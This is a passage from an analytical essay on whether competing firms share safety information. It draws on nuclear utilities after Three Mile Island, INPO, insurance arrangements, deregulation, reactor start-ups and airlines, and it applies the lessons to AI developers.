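Being harmed by one another's accidents does not always make firms more open, however. Trout recounts that when the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging evidence about both companies began to come out. Other nuclear owners, who wanted no more bad publicity, pressed the two to settle, and they abruptly did. The fear that led utilities to be frank with one another also led them to withhold information from everyone else.

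### Cancelled plants and new rules

An accident first affects other firms through public opinion and regulation. *Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island* (Bowen, Castanias and Daley, 1983) reports that after the accident, US utilities cancelled several proposed plants, safety rules became stricter, and the NRC took longer to certify newly completed reactors. The certification delay hurt utilities that had paid for a plant but could not yet run it.

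An accident can also harm the nuclear industry in other countries. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan shut nearly all its reactors for several years. Camacho reports that the accident also halted an expected revival of nuclear construction in the United States and spurred Germany to abandon nuclear power. Jeff Place, an executive vice president of INPO, still argues to the new reactor companies that they share a common fate. He told Camacho in 2026 that the entire industry was at risk if the nuclear community did not come together.

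It is hard to say how much of the American nuclear industry's decline was due to Three Mile Island, because nuclear power was already costing far more than utilities had expected. It is also unclear how much of the accident's cost to the industry fell on investors. Where a state commission let a utility charge customers for the modifications that new rules required, the utility itself lost less than the industry's total bill suggests. Territorial monopoly, which let utilities be candid with little to lose, may therefore also have reduced their losses from another utility's accident.

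### Premiums for other owners' accidents

American law also makes each nuclear owner pay directly for serious accidents elsewhere. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits the industry's liability for harm to the public and sets out who pays. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), each site must carry $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident causes more damage than that, the owners of all the country's large reactors share the excess equally, each paying a "retrospective premium" that falls due only after the accident.

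| Payment | When it falls due | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Liability insurance at the site of the accident | Damage to the public | $500 million per site |
| Retrospective premium from every reactor | Damage above $500 million at any one site | $158.0 million per reactor, or $165.9 million with a 5 per cent surcharge |
| Retrospective premium in any one year | As above | $24.7 million per reactor |

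According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, 94 of the pool's 95 reactors still operate, and the other, at San Onofre in California, has shut down but still takes part. The total available for one accident, including the surcharge and the first $500 million, is about $16.3 billion.

Suppose an accident causes $2.4 billion of damage to the public. The site's own insurance covers $500 million, and the remaining $1.9 billion is split equally among 95 reactors, at $20 million each. An owner with a perfect operating record would pay the same per reactor as an owner with a poor one.

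Constellation Energy, whose holdings are equivalent to about 21 reactors on these figures, puts its maximum share at about $3.5 billion, with no more than $520 million payable in a year. If a disclosure by Constellation cut the probability of such an accident by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save the company $3.5 million in expected premiums alone. The same cut in probability would save the owner of a single reactor about $166,000. An equal charge per reactor therefore gives large owners much more reason than small ones to help other owners.

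These premiums cannot explain what happened after 1979, though. Insurers paid about $71 million for the Three Mile Island accident. That amount fell within the first layer of coverage, so other owners owed no retrospective premium. As of early 2025, no American nuclear accident had exceeded the first layer.

The timing also fits poorly with the common-fate thesis. Congress created the shared premium in 1975, which made the utilities financially liable for one another's disasters. Yet they did little about one another's safety at first, and Trout points out that they did not form an effective self-regulatory body until they had experienced a major accident.

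One possible reason is that p, the other factor in p × D, seemed small. A disclosure cannot reduce a rival's probability of an accident by more than the whole of that probability. If executives in 1975 thought that a serious accident had a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening, then even a disclosure that removed the danger completely would have had a p of 0.00001. With a D of $1 billion, the benefit would have been worth $10,000. Three Mile Island may have changed the utilities' behaviour as much by raising their estimate of the danger as by showing them what an accident would cost.

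### The mutual insurer

A second insurance arrangement gives INPO's grades financial consequences. After the accident, the NRC began requiring owners to insure the cost of stabilising and decontaminating their own sites. The minimum cover is now $1.06 billion per site, and the only company that sells it is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the utilities it insures.

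NEIL requires its members to take an active part in INPO. A utility that left INPO would have to tell NEIL promptly and show how it would obtain equivalent oversight. *Changing Business as Usual* found that no utility had ever done this, and that NEIL's board would quickly discuss withdrawing cover from one that did. INPO membership is less voluntary than it sounds, because the law requires insurance that only NEIL offers, and NEIL expects its customers to belong. INPO's performance ratings affect NEIL's premiums. NEIL's representatives read the ratings at INPO's office and don't receive copies.

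NEIL can also charge its members after a run of heavy losses. AM Best, which rates insurers' finances, reported in 2026 that NEIL could demand up to ten times a member's annual premium but had never done so. Constellation's maximum is about $297 million a year. In good times, NEIL distributes money to its members. Constellation's share was $59 million in 2023, $44 million in 2024 and an estimated $114 million in 2025. A serious accident at another company's plant could end these payments even if NEIL never demanded an extra premium.

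Trout suggests that mutual insurers such as NEIL deal with collective problems better than insurers owned by outside shareholders. An ordinary insurance pool covered the utilities' liability before Three Mile Island and did not prevent the accident, but so much else changed after 1979 that the effect of mutual ownership is hard to isolate. Trout also places NEIL's creation after the accident, while Constellation dates it to 1973. In either case, NEIL's connection with INPO came after the accident.

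### Contagion and diversion

So far the effects of a rival's accident have all been losses. Economists call this contagion, the spread of an economic shock from one firm to others. Where customers can choose their supplier there may also be diversion, in which customers leave the firm that had the accident and take their business to its competitors. The two work in opposite directions:

D = loss from contagion − gain from diversion

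A monopoly utility gained almost nothing from a neighbouring utility's accident, because it could sell the neighbour spare electricity but could not take over its customers.

For competitors, the second term can be larger than the first. Suppose an accident at one firm costs its rival $1,500 million through new rules and lost public confidence. If the rival also wins customers worth $500 million in profit, its D is 1,000, as in the earlier worked example. If it wins customers worth $2,500 million, its D is −1,000, and it withholds its incident report, as in that example. It does so because it is better off when the other firm has an accident, even though it has no production method to protect.

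The firm breaks even at a D of −500, where the benefit of sharing is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, the same as the cost. A competitor that expects to profit somewhat from its rival's accident may therefore still share, because it values the reports it gets in return. If it can free ride and get those reports without sharing, then sharing is worthwhile only if D exceeds 1,500, which means the rival's accident would have to harm it substantially.

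These figures use a small p. When a disclosure would greatly improve the rival's safety, p is larger and the sign of D matters more, because p multiplies both gains and losses. The more useful a warning is, the more reason a firm has to share it if D is positive, or to withhold it if D is negative.

When customers can switch to a rival after an accident, firms may also be tempted to publicise each other's mistakes. Utilities that don't compete for customers can easily follow INPO's rule against using members' information for competitive advantage. The rule would be harder to follow if a firm could win a large contract by leaking a rival's report.

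### What share prices show

Researchers have tried to measure D with event studies, which use share prices to estimate how investors valued a piece of news. They first work out how a share normally moves with the market:

expected return = α + β × market return

Here β is the share's sensitivity to the market and α is its average return apart from the market's movements. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected return. If α is zero, β is 0.4 and the market falls by 2 per cent, the share's expected return is −0.8 per cent. If the share actually falls by 5 per cent, its abnormal return is −4.2 per cent. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over several weeks.

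Chen, Linke and Zumwalt (1983), in *An Event-Time Analysis of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident*, applied this method to 17 utilities that operated their own reactors and 28 that had no nuclear investment. They used weekly returns for the 60 weeks before and the 60 weeks after the accident. They also examined General Public Utilities (GPU), the parent company of Metropolitan Edison.

| Shares | β before | β after | Standard deviation of weekly returns before | After |
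|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 nuclear utilities | 0.35 | 0.35 | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| 28 non-nuclear utilities | 0.37 | 0.35 | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| GPU | 0.44 | 0.86 | 1.8% | 7.9% |
| Whole market | 1 | 1 | 1.9% | 2.1% |

GPU's cumulative abnormal return reached −121.6 per cent after a year. (It can go below −100 per cent because it is a sum of weekly percentages.) For the other utilities, nuclear or not, the cumulative figure fluctuated around zero, and Chen and colleagues concluded that the accident had a negligible effect on them. Their shares became about twice as volatile, but volatility rose almost as much at utilities without a reactor as at those with one, so something other than nuclear risk may have been the cause.

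This is weaker evidence against the common-fate thesis than it first appears. Chen and colleagues ran a second test that allowed each share's sensitivity to the market to change after the accident. They found no statistically significant abnormal return even for GPU, which had cut its dividend and warned shareholders in May 1979 that it faced bankruptcy without government help. A test that cannot detect the loss at GPU is unlikely to detect a smaller one elsewhere. The volatility in their results implies that chance alone would typically move the nuclear group's cumulative return by about 15 per cent over 60 weeks, so they could easily have missed a lasting loss of a tenth of these companies' value.

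Bowen and colleagues used daily returns, which make a sudden fall easier to see, and reached the opposite conclusion. Ferstl (2012), in *The Effect of the Japan 2011 Disaster*, reports that they found statistically significant negative abnormal returns for utility shares, particularly at companies with nuclear plants in operation or planned. *More on the Impact of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident* continued the dispute by repeating Chen and colleagues' objection to simple cumulative returns.

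Other studies mostly support contagion. *Investor perceptions of nuclear power* finds that nuclear utilities lost significant market value relative to non-nuclear ones at three moments between 1978 and 1982, including the accident itself and the summer of 1980, when investors realised that cleaning up after such an accident could cost more than $1 billion and that insurance would not cover all of it. So the fall reflected both what investors had learned about each company's own risks and their fear of a public backlash.

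The losses were also uneven. *A Comparison of the Effects of the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island Nuclear Accidents* reports that share prices fell further at companies with more nuclear capacity after Three Mile Island, but not after Chernobyl in 1986. Heavily nuclear companies that were already in trouble with the NRC lost more than others, as did those with reactors near cities. Investors evidently did not think an accident at one utility threatened all the others equally. A well-run company had less to lose from another's accident than a badly run one, yet INPO depended on the well-run companies to lend their experts.

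Contagion also occurs where firms compete. Kalra, Henderson and Raines (1995), in *Contagion Effects in the Chemical Industry Following the Bhopal Disaster*, studied share returns after the 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in India. Other chemical producers suffered small but statistically significant losses, which later gains fully offset. Kalra and colleagues interpret this as a sign that investors overreacted at first. Some of the recovery could also reflect investors' expectations that rivals would gain business from Union Carbide, since a share price reflects only the net effect of contagion and diverted business.

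Insurance prices measure part of the loss more directly. *Changing Business as Usual* cites early reports that, after the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010, premiums rose by 15 to 25 per cent for shallow-water drilling and by up to 50 per cent for deepwater rigs. Companies with no connection to the blowout had to pay more to insure the same work. Trout mentions a similar effect among airlines, where demand for commercial flights has dropped after fatal accidents even though passengers could have chosen other carriers.

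The evidence supports Rees on the direction of the effect more than on its size. Utilities with reactors probably did lose value after Three Mile Island, but the loss was so small that researchers disagree about whether it existed. Rees's thesis could still be right, because the executives who founded INPO acted on their fear of another accident, while share prices in 1979 mainly reflected investors' reaction to Three Mile Island.

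### The sign of D for AI developers

For AI, the direction of the effect probably depends on the kind of failure. Trout separates failures that customers notice from rare catastrophes. For example, chatbots often present invented claims as fact, and he argues that a company that solved this problem would gain a substantial competitive advantage. Part of that advantage would come from its rivals' errors, which give customers a reason to switch, so D is probably negative for failures that customers notice.

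He thinks catastrophes are different. If an AI system helped a criminal make a biological weapon or disabled critical infrastructure, the public might lose trust in the whole industry and governments might restrict all of it. D would then be positive for every developer, including those with safer systems.

The effect of an accident on rivals also depends on how well customers can tell the companies apart. Trout notes that users of consumer chatbots can consult published comparisons of how often each one invents facts. A business that builds a model into its operations finds it much harder to judge the risks, because the systems are complex, their training data is secret and they change quickly. If customers cannot distinguish safe developers from unsafe ones, they may respond to an accident by avoiding them all. Independent audits and insurance could help them choose, but an accident would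 then be more likely to send customers to a safer rival and less likely to drive them away from the whole industry. Better public information about safety could therefore weaken one of the developers' motives for sharing information privately.

A positive D, however large, gives a developer a reason to warn its rivals but no additional reason to spend money on its own safety. When firms share a reputation, each bears only part of the damage its own carelessness causes, so it can cut corners and rely on the others' good conduct. Trout expects this temptation to be strong in an industry as competitive as AI. INPO counters it with inspections and grades, which require far more access than an exchange of warnings.

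Trout gives another reason for sharing that does not depend on profit. Several developers may all want to do good but judge imperfectly whether a new system is safe. The developer that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to release the system, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. If each developer independently has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous system is safe, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is nearly 10 per cent with five developers and about 18 per cent with ten. If they compared test results before release, the more cautious developers could warn the one about to err.

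Developers may still give a common catastrophe little weight. Many are unprofitable startups that need rapid growth to keep their investors, and Trout thinks their managers find the danger of falling behind competitors more vivid than that of a rare disaster. The utilities were in a similar position between 1975 and 1979, when they were liable for one another's accidents but had not yet seen a serious one. The comparison casts doubt on proposals to make AI developers jointly liable for the damage from a catastrophe. Joint liability would raise D, but Trout warns that it may not be enough to make them act together, and he cites the utilities' shared premium as an example.

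The effect on rivals therefore depends largely on how governments respond to a serious accident. If they restrict every developer, rivals will probably lose more from contagion than they gain in new business. But Trout also observes that American administrations of both parties increasingly regard AI as critical to national security and the economy, which makes a rescue more plausible. If a government protected the industry and punished only the company at fault, competitors could take that company's customers.

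## Nuclear operators before 1979, as monopolies in INPO, and after markets opened

Eighteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio made nearly the same mistake with a reactor from the same manufacturer. Toledo Edison ran Davis-Besse, and Metropolitan Edison ran Three Mile Island. Toledo Edison could have told Metropolitan Edison about the mistake without losing customers, because the two utilities had protected territories in different states. Since 1975, each had also been liable for part of the damage from any very large accident at the other's plant. The lesson still didn't reach Metropolitan Edison, which suggests that freedom from competition is not enough to make companies share safety information.

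### Davis-Besse, 1977

On September 24, 1977, Davis-Besse was running at about 9 per cent of full power when its steam generators lost their normal supply of water. A relief valve on the reactor's cooling system opened and stuck open. The instruments made the operators think the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, as the crew at Three Mile Island would do in 1979. After about twenty minutes, the Davis-Besse operators realised that the valve was open and shut off the line. The reactor had been producing little heat, and the core was not damaged. The reactor at Three Mile Island was close to full power when its valve stuck, and its operators took more than two hours to stop the leak.

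Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied both reactors, investigated the Davis-Besse event. One of its engineers, Joseph Kelly, wrote in November 1977 that customers needed clearer instructions about when to leave the emergency cooling on. A more senior engineer, Bert Dunn, repeated the point more forcefully in February 1978 and warned that the same mistake at full power could uncover the core. Others at the company worried that leaving the pumps on might overfill the system, and nobody settled the question. The Kemeny Commission found that operators had still received no new instructions when the Three Mile Island accident happened, thirteen months after Dunn's warning. The plant's owner later sued Babcock & Wilcox for failing to pass on the warning.

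The NRC knew about Davis-Besse too. Utilities routinely sent it reports of malfunctions, but the Kemeny Commission found that the NRC had no systematic way to search them for dangers that several plants might share. Rees reports in his history of INPO that each utility at the time was an "island unto itself".

Competition explains little of this failure. Babcock & Wilcox had rivals and a product to protect, but the Kemeny Commission described a warning that got lost inside the company, not a decision to hide it. The utilities had almost no competitive reason to withhold safety information from each other. Nobody in the industry was responsible for collecting the reports, working out which ones mattered and making sure that operators acted on them.

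No single utility had much reason to pay for reviewing the whole industry's event reports. Suppose each of fifty utilities needed two engineers to read them all. Together they would employ a hundred people, most of them reading the same documents, when one office might do the work with ten. But a utility that set up the office alone would pay the whole cost, and the other forty-nine would get most of the benefit. Utilities had this problem even though, as monopolies, they had one less reason to keep information secret.

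### What changed under the same monopolies

INPO's programme for screening events, the Significant Event Evaluation and Information Network (SEE-IN), began in 1980. INPO at first ran it with a safety centre at the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the body through which utilities had paid for joint research since the early 1970s. INPO wrote recommendations for the most important events, and its inspectors checked on their next visit to each plant whether it had carried them out.

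This system would have handled a warning such as Dunn's differently. An analyst outside both the manufacturer and the utility would have read the account of Davis-Besse, a report would have gone to every operator, and an inspector could later have asked the crew at Three Mile Island what they would do if the same valve stuck. The programme still works broadly this way. In an interview, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), the INPO executive vice president said that software now tags incoming events by keyword to help staff find trends.

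Monopoly alone was not enough to make the utilities share safety information. When SEE-IN began, they had the same territories as before, and state commissions set their prices in the same way. But they had since seen a reactor partly melt at Three Mile Island and had created INPO, which had staff, inspectors and a president, the retired admiral Dennis Wilkinson.

The industry's record improved greatly in the following years. Nuclear Engineering International reported in 1999 that significant events per reactor had fallen from 2.38 in 1985 to 0.04 in 1998. By 1997 plants could produce 81.6 per cent of their maximum output, up from about 63 per cent in 1980. Higher output is difficult to fake, so its rise over the same period suggests that the fall in events was not just a result of less candid reporting. Nearly all of this improvement came before any utility sold a reactor to a merchant owner,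 so competition among plant owners cannot have caused it.

INPO did not bring every plant up to standard. In *Enhancing Performance in a Time of Change*, a November 1996 speech to INPO's assembled chief executives, NRC chairman Jackson (1996) said that plants such as Dresden in Illinois and Indian Point 3 in New York remained a concern "year after year". She also asked the executives to make sure that employees could raise safety problems without fear of retaliation. INPO had existed for seventeen years and most competition had yet to arrive, but she evidently thought that managers at some plants had trouble getting bad news from their own staff.

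### How half the reactors came to compete

Federal laws of 1978 and 1992 opened the way to competition in electricity generation, and in the late 1990s many states began restructuring. They kept the local wires as a monopoly and separated them from the power plants, which would sell electricity in regional wholesale markets. Regulators encouraged utilities to sell their plants, partly because a company that owned both the wires and some of the plants might favour its own power. The sales also helped utilities recover what they had spent on plants that could not earn back their cost at market prices.

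At the end of 1998, traditional utilities still owned every American power reactor. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2011) reports that 48 of the country's 103 reactors then passed to independent power producers, 36 between 1999 and 2002 and 12 between 2004 and 2007. One of the first was the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which AmerGen, a joint venture of British Energy and PECO Energy, agreed to buy for $100 million, including $71 million for fuel. PECO was the former Philadelphia Electric, whose managers had lost their jobs over Peach Bottom a decade earlier. Nuclear Engineering International put the price at a tenth of the station's book value.

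Under cost-of-service regulation, a utility whose reactor broke down ran its other plants harder and usually recovered the extra cost from customers. State commissions could refuse to allow this, but Davis and Wolfram say the commissions rarely did, because they found it hard to tell bad management from bad luck and did not want to seem to put pressure on safety decisions. A merchant owner has to bear the loss itself. At a wholesale price of $60 per megawatt-hour, a plant with two reactors and a capacity of 2,000 megawatts earns $120,000 an hour. Shutting down saves only the fuel, about $7 per megawatt-hour, because the owner still has to pay the staff, so each hour of shutdown costs the owner about $106,000 in profit.

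Competition therefore raised R, the value of the lessons a firm receives from others. Some monopoly utilities already had a similar incentive. By the end of 1990, sixty reactors in sixteen states were under schemes that rewarded good performance. From 1988, for instance, Pacific Gas and Electric received a fixed payment for every kilowatt-hour from its Diablo Canyon plant in California, and the plant's output rose substantially. These utilities kept more of the benefit of a good idea but still had no rival to take their customers.

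### What people feared in the 1990s

Officials who worried about competition worried mostly about money. Jackson told INPO's chief executives about Maine Yankee, a plant where an NRC team had just found significant deficiencies. The team traced them to two related causes: pressure to produce cheap power, which had limited spending on repairs, and the staff's lack of a questioning attitude. Jackson asked her own staff to find ways to identify plants where financial stress might be affecting safety. She also said she considered adequate safety "entirely compatible" with deregulation. Maine Yankee had come under this pressure while utilities still owned it, so the danger she described predated merchant ownership.

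A narrower worry was that operators would stop telling one another about their problems. The NRC's *Effects of Deregulation on Safety*, completed in 2001 by researchers at the University of Wisconsin and two consultancies, examined how competition had affected American airlines, American railroads and British nuclear power, and how it might affect American reactors. It noted that the US nuclear industry had relied heavily on INPO and EPRI, and suggested that a struggling company might be unable to spare money or staff for joint programmes, while a successful one might prefer to keep its methods to itself. It also reported concern that railroads had been under-reporting safety problems since deregulation, though railroads that withhold information from a regulator do not necessarily withhold it from each other.

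Industry leaders argued that nuclear operators still needed one another. Joe Colvin, president of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobbying group, acknowledged in 1997 that some people expected operators to become reluctant to share information, but said nuclear plants generally competed with coal, gas and sometimes renewable energy rather than with each other. William Lee of Duke Power, who had helped to found INPO, said it was "in our competitive self-interest that each nuclear plant succeed".

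Lee's argument relies on the common fate of nuclear operators, and Colvin's on the structure of the electricity market. Both men spoke for an industry that wanted regulators to approve of restructuring, and neither could yet point to experience with merchant reactors. Colvin's point was also not entirely true, because two reactors that sell into the same regional market do compete, even if coal and gas plants supply most of the power.

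The clearest example of operating information becoming commercially sensitive came from the power grid. At the NRC's *Briefing on Electric Utility Restructuring* (1997), Phil Harris, president of PJM, the organisation that ran the mid-Atlantic grid, said that the exchange of information might be the "Achilles heel" of the new system. PJM needed to know in advance how much fuel power plants had so that it could prevent outages. Fuel had begun to run short during an emergency in January 1994. Under competition, a rival could use the same information to predict when a plant would have to stop and prices would rise.

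PJM responded by making itself an intermediary that did not trade electricity. It kept security data on a separate network from the information it gave traders, and it wanted contracts that would entitle it to whatever it needed. When Jackson, who chaired the meeting, asked whether competition threatened the exchange of data with neighbouring grids, Harris said no and predicted that the exchange would improve. The grid is an unusually favourable case, since a company that withholds data may black out its own customers within minutes. But PJM showed that companies can give sensitive information to a body that serves all of them without showing it to their rivals.

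The NRC left the sharing of operating experience to INPO and its members and did not adopt special measures to protect it. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Effects of Electric Utility Deregulation* lists requirements that companies without regulated prices give extra assurance that they can pay to dismantle their plants, meet additional financial standards and report changes of ownership.

### Output and safety after the sales

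Davis and Wolfram tested whether the sales changed how well reactors ran. They used monthly data for every American power reactor over forty years to compare the reactors that were sold with those that stayed with regulated utilities. This design, known as difference-in-differences, removes changes that affected the whole industry. For example, if sold reactors went from 80 to 91 per cent of maximum output while unsold ones went from 80 to 83 per cent, the estimated effect of the sale would be 11 − 3 = 8 percentage points. The estimate is valid only if the two groups would have improved equally without the sales.

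In a June 2011 draft, Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram estimated that deregulation and the consolidation of ownership were associated with a 10 per cent increase in operating efficiency. Most of the increase came from fewer and shorter shutdowns, and the effect was largest in spring and autumn, when most plants refuel. They estimated that the gain produced more than 40 billion extra kilowatt-hours a year, worth about $2.5 billion. Reactors of different types, ages and manufacturers all improved. Companies with many reactors improved somewhat more, but consolidation explained very little of the overall increase.

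Davis and Wolfram's only measure of safety was the number of automatic emergency shutdowns, which fell after the sales. If the sales had no effect, a fall that large would still appear by chance about nine times in a hundred, which is too often to be confident that the sales helped. But the data were precise enough to rule out an increase of more than 5 per cent. Emergency shutdowns cost a merchant owner money, so they are the kind of safety problem that competition should make owners most eager to avoid. Owners have less financial reason to replace a worn part in a backup system that may never have to run.

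Catherine Hausman's 2014 study *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* also compared sold and unsold reactors, but with a wider set of measures, including fires, workers' exposure to radiation and unplanned events that could lead to an accident. She found that safety improved and output rose after the sales. Lei and Tsai criticised her analysis in 2019 and Hausman replied, so the safety improvement is contested. The rise in output has better support, because electricity is easy to measure and serious accidents are too rare to be a useful measure of safety.

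Neither study measured sharing. Merchant owners may have improved because they had more to gain from the lessons INPO sent them, or because they worked harder on their own. The gap between sold and unsold reactors may have opened because merchants kept their best methods secret, so utilities could not copy them. It could also have opened if merchants shared everything but utilities saw less reason to adopt their methods, since the utilities' customers would soon receive most of the savings. If utilities did copy the merchants, comparing the two groups understates how much the merchants improved, because the unsold reactors would have improved too.

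### What happened to the exchange itself

Funding for joint research is more direct evidence, and it supports part of the fear. According to GAO figures in the NRC study, utilities' contributions to EPRI fell by almost a third between 1994 and 1996, faster than their total research spending. Of 80 utilities that GAO surveyed, 12 left EPRI in those two years. Many utilities were moving money from joint projects that helped everyone to private ones that might give them an advantage over other companies. No state had yet fully opened its market and no utility had sold a reactor, so the prospect of competition was enough to cause this shift.

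However, participation in EPRI's nuclear programme apparently fell less than participation in its other work, because utilities saw nuclear safety research as good for the entire industry rather than as a source of competitive advantage. This matches the distinction between production methods and the kinds of safety information that give rivals little to use. The study reports the smaller decline as a judgement, without separate figures for nuclear research, and some of the overall decline was ordinary cost-cutting. It is still the best sign from this period that competition affected what companies would share more than whether they would share at all.

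No utility had left INPO by 2011, when *Changing Business as Usual* appeared and the main wave of reactor sales was over. This is weak evidence that they stayed willingly, because their mutual insurer required membership. A merchant owner could also stay a member and pay its dues while telling INPO as little as possible. INPO's reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot compare how often or how candidly merchant plants and utilities report.

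Public evidence suggests that the exchange of information did not decline. Place told Gallier that since about 2023 every plant INPO works with has reported the same set of data, from the condition of individual components to the number of events. Owners can compare their reactors with the rest of the industry. INPO, EPRI and the Nuclear Energy Institute are building a language model on more than forty years of INPO's data, along with EPRI's research and public NRC records, and hope to offer it to the whole American industry. Many of the companies whose experience it would draw on now sell power at market prices. But most of these data describe what happened at a plant and would reveal little about a company's bargaining position or bids.

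Competition also led operators to cooperate in new ways. Five Midwestern companies formed the Nuclear Management Company to buy fuel, analyse risks and spread good practice across their plants. Another group, including Pacific Gas and Electric and the Texas company TXU, agreed to share staff and resources. Cooperation let smaller companies match the economies of a large fleet without selling their reactors. By one estimate from 2000 in the NRC study, some form of consolidation had affected about 60 per cent of American plants. A representative of one reactor vendor told the researchers that cooperation among vendors was also unprecedented, mostly in support of groups of plant owners.

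Where owners merged instead, their exchange of lessons became internal to one company. By 2011 the three largest companies controlled more than a third of US nuclear capacity. An owner of twenty reactors can use a good idea at all of them without considering whether a competitor will benefit. It also suffers more from an accident anywhere in the industry, as the 2001 study pointed out, and has more assets to lose before bankruptcy would limit its losses. Part of the exchange may therefore have survived because restructuring left fewer companies to persuade, rather than because competitors were content to share.

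### Why electricity is a mild test

Merchant reactors compete, but their operators lose little by helping a rival. Every plant sells identical electricity at the market price, so an operator that improves does not win its neighbour's customers. Reactors also run around the clock whenever they can, because they cost little to run once built. A rival's improvement hurts other operators only by adding to supply and lowering the price slightly.

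Suppose the owner of the 2,000-megawatt plant teaches a rival how to shorten the refuelling of a 1,000-megawatt reactor by ten days. At the prices above, the rival earns an extra $12.7 million. If its additional power lowers the market price by 50 cents per megawatt-hour over those ten days, the teacher loses

2,000 megawatts × 240 hours × $0.50 = $240,000

It recovers this if what it learns in return saves its own plant two and a quarter hours of shutdown. The figure for the fall in price is invented, but a very large fall would be hard to justify. PJM's customers used at least 26,000 megawatts at all times, so a single 1,000-megawatt reactor would supply less than 4 per cent of their demand.

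The cost rises with the amount of other power the owner sells in the same market. A company running 20,000 megawatts of power plants of all kinds there would lose $2.4 million from the same advice, and would have to shorten its nuclear plant's shutdown by almost a day to recover the money. Such a company also gains slightly from a rival's ordinary breakdown, because prices rise. D can be negative for merchant owners in this limited sense, but a breakdown that frightened the public or the NRC would cost them far more than they could earn from a few days of higher prices.

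AI developers face a stronger kind of competition than merchant reactor owners, since a rival that copies a useful technique may win customers with it. They also design the systems they operate, whereas merchant owners, like the utilities before them, mostly ran reactors designed by vendors and had fewer secrets that a visiting engineer could see.

The order of events also limits the comparison. INPO had been operating for about twenty years when merchant owners appeared. It had an established routine, trained inspectors and the insurer's support, and anyone who bought a reactor got a plant whose staff already knew how to work with INPO. INPO's survival shows that competitors can maintain an exchange that monopolies built, but not that competitors would have built one themselves. AI developers are still at the building stage.

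### Reactor start-ups in 2026

The companies now developing new kinds of reactor resemble AI developers in several ways. They compete with one another, and their investors expect them to move quickly. Many design the reactor they hope to sell, and some plan to own and run the plants themselves. Most have no experience of INPO and lack the old utilities' habits, but they must decide whether to join.

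In April 2026 Camacho asked all nine companies in the Department of Energy's pilot programme whether they intended to join INPO. The programme's goal was to have new reactors sustaining a nuclear reaction by July 4 that year. Their positions were:

| Companies | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Natura Resources | Already in INPO's programme for suppliers |
| Oklo | Hoped to join that programme, possibly in 2026 |
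| Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission, Last Energy | Made no commitment but called membership possible |
| Radiant Industries, Terrestrial Energy | Replied without saying whether they would join |
| Antares Nuclear, Valar Atomics | Did not reply |

None of the companies that answered gave rivalry with the others as a reason for staying out, though a company worried about its secrets might not say so to a reporter. In January, Gallier had asked Place whether competition between developers, and the investors behind them, was making it harder to work with newcomers. Place answered that the newcomers had "a lot of intellectual property to consider" and that it was understandable for them to protect their designs. INPO was therefore preparing non-disclosure agreements. He still wanted them to share their experience of construction and operation, and spoke of finding "the right level of sharing".

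Competition does affect these companies, but according to Place the sensitive part is the design. A non-disclosure agreement with INPO can protect a drawing from other start-ups, but it is less useful if an inspector on loan from a competitor has to see the design to judge the plant. Place did not explain how INPO would handle that situation.

Other explanations fit the pattern at least as well. Many of the companies have no operating plant to discuss. It is also unclear what INPO can offer the pilot reactors. The Department of Energy authorises them, not the NRC, and Place told Gallier that INPO had not settled on any form of support for them. A company seeking a usual NRC licence must meet federal rules on operator training, and INPO runs the industry's accreditation process for that training, so the company has a practical reason to deal with INPO early. A company in the pilot can put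 that off until it wants to sell power commercially.

INPO's demands are another deterrent. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, told Camacho that INPO's assessments were "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". In response to concerns about cost, Place said that recovering from a simple emergency shutdown costs a plant about $10 million. That argument is persuasive for operators of large reactors with a history of shutdowns, but a start-up trying to get a very small reactor running by a political deadline may reasonably find it unconvincing, whether or not it has competitors.

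TerraPower began building its first commercial reactor in Wyoming in April 2026, according to POWER Magazine's *State of the Nuclear Industry 2026* (2026). It was already in INPO's supplier programme, as were several of its rivals. On July 21 it announced that INPO had accepted it as a member, and Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026) reported that no other developer of advanced reactors had gone so far. If rivalry were the main obstacle, the companies with the most valuable designs and the strongest competitors should hold back longest, but so far the opposite has happened. Companies seem to become more involved with INPO as they approach construction and operation, though one new member with an unfinished plant is weak evidence of a trend.

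More evidence should come soon. Five reactor designs achieved a sustained nuclear reaction between June and early November, according to POWER Magazine's *A Syzygy in Nuclear Energy* (2026), so developers are starting to gain operating experience that others could use. The NRC also plans to cut its routine inspections by 40 per cent, which will leave the industry to find more problems itself.

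## Airlines and offshore oil companies: safety sharing among competitors

Airlines are a harder test than merchant reactors of whether competition stops companies from sharing safety information. The operator of a better-run reactor does not win its neighbour's customers, but a passenger who loses faith in one airline can often book with another. US airlines have set their own domestic fares and routes since the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978. Even so, they pool pilots' reports of their own errors and recorder data from millions of flights. They built most of that exchange while they were competing, whereas merchant reactor owners inherited theirs from monopolies.

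### A warning that stayed inside one airline

On December 1, 1974, a TWA jet approaching Dulles airport, outside Washington, descended too early and struck a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood the controller's clearance. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly cleared the ground. United's pilots told their company, which warned its other crews, but the warning did not reach TWA.

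At the time, the Civil Aeronautics Board, a federal agency, controlled fares and decided which airlines could fly each route, so airlines competed on schedules and service but not on price. United probably had little to lose by telling TWA, but, as with Davis-Besse, nobody was responsible for passing on the warning.

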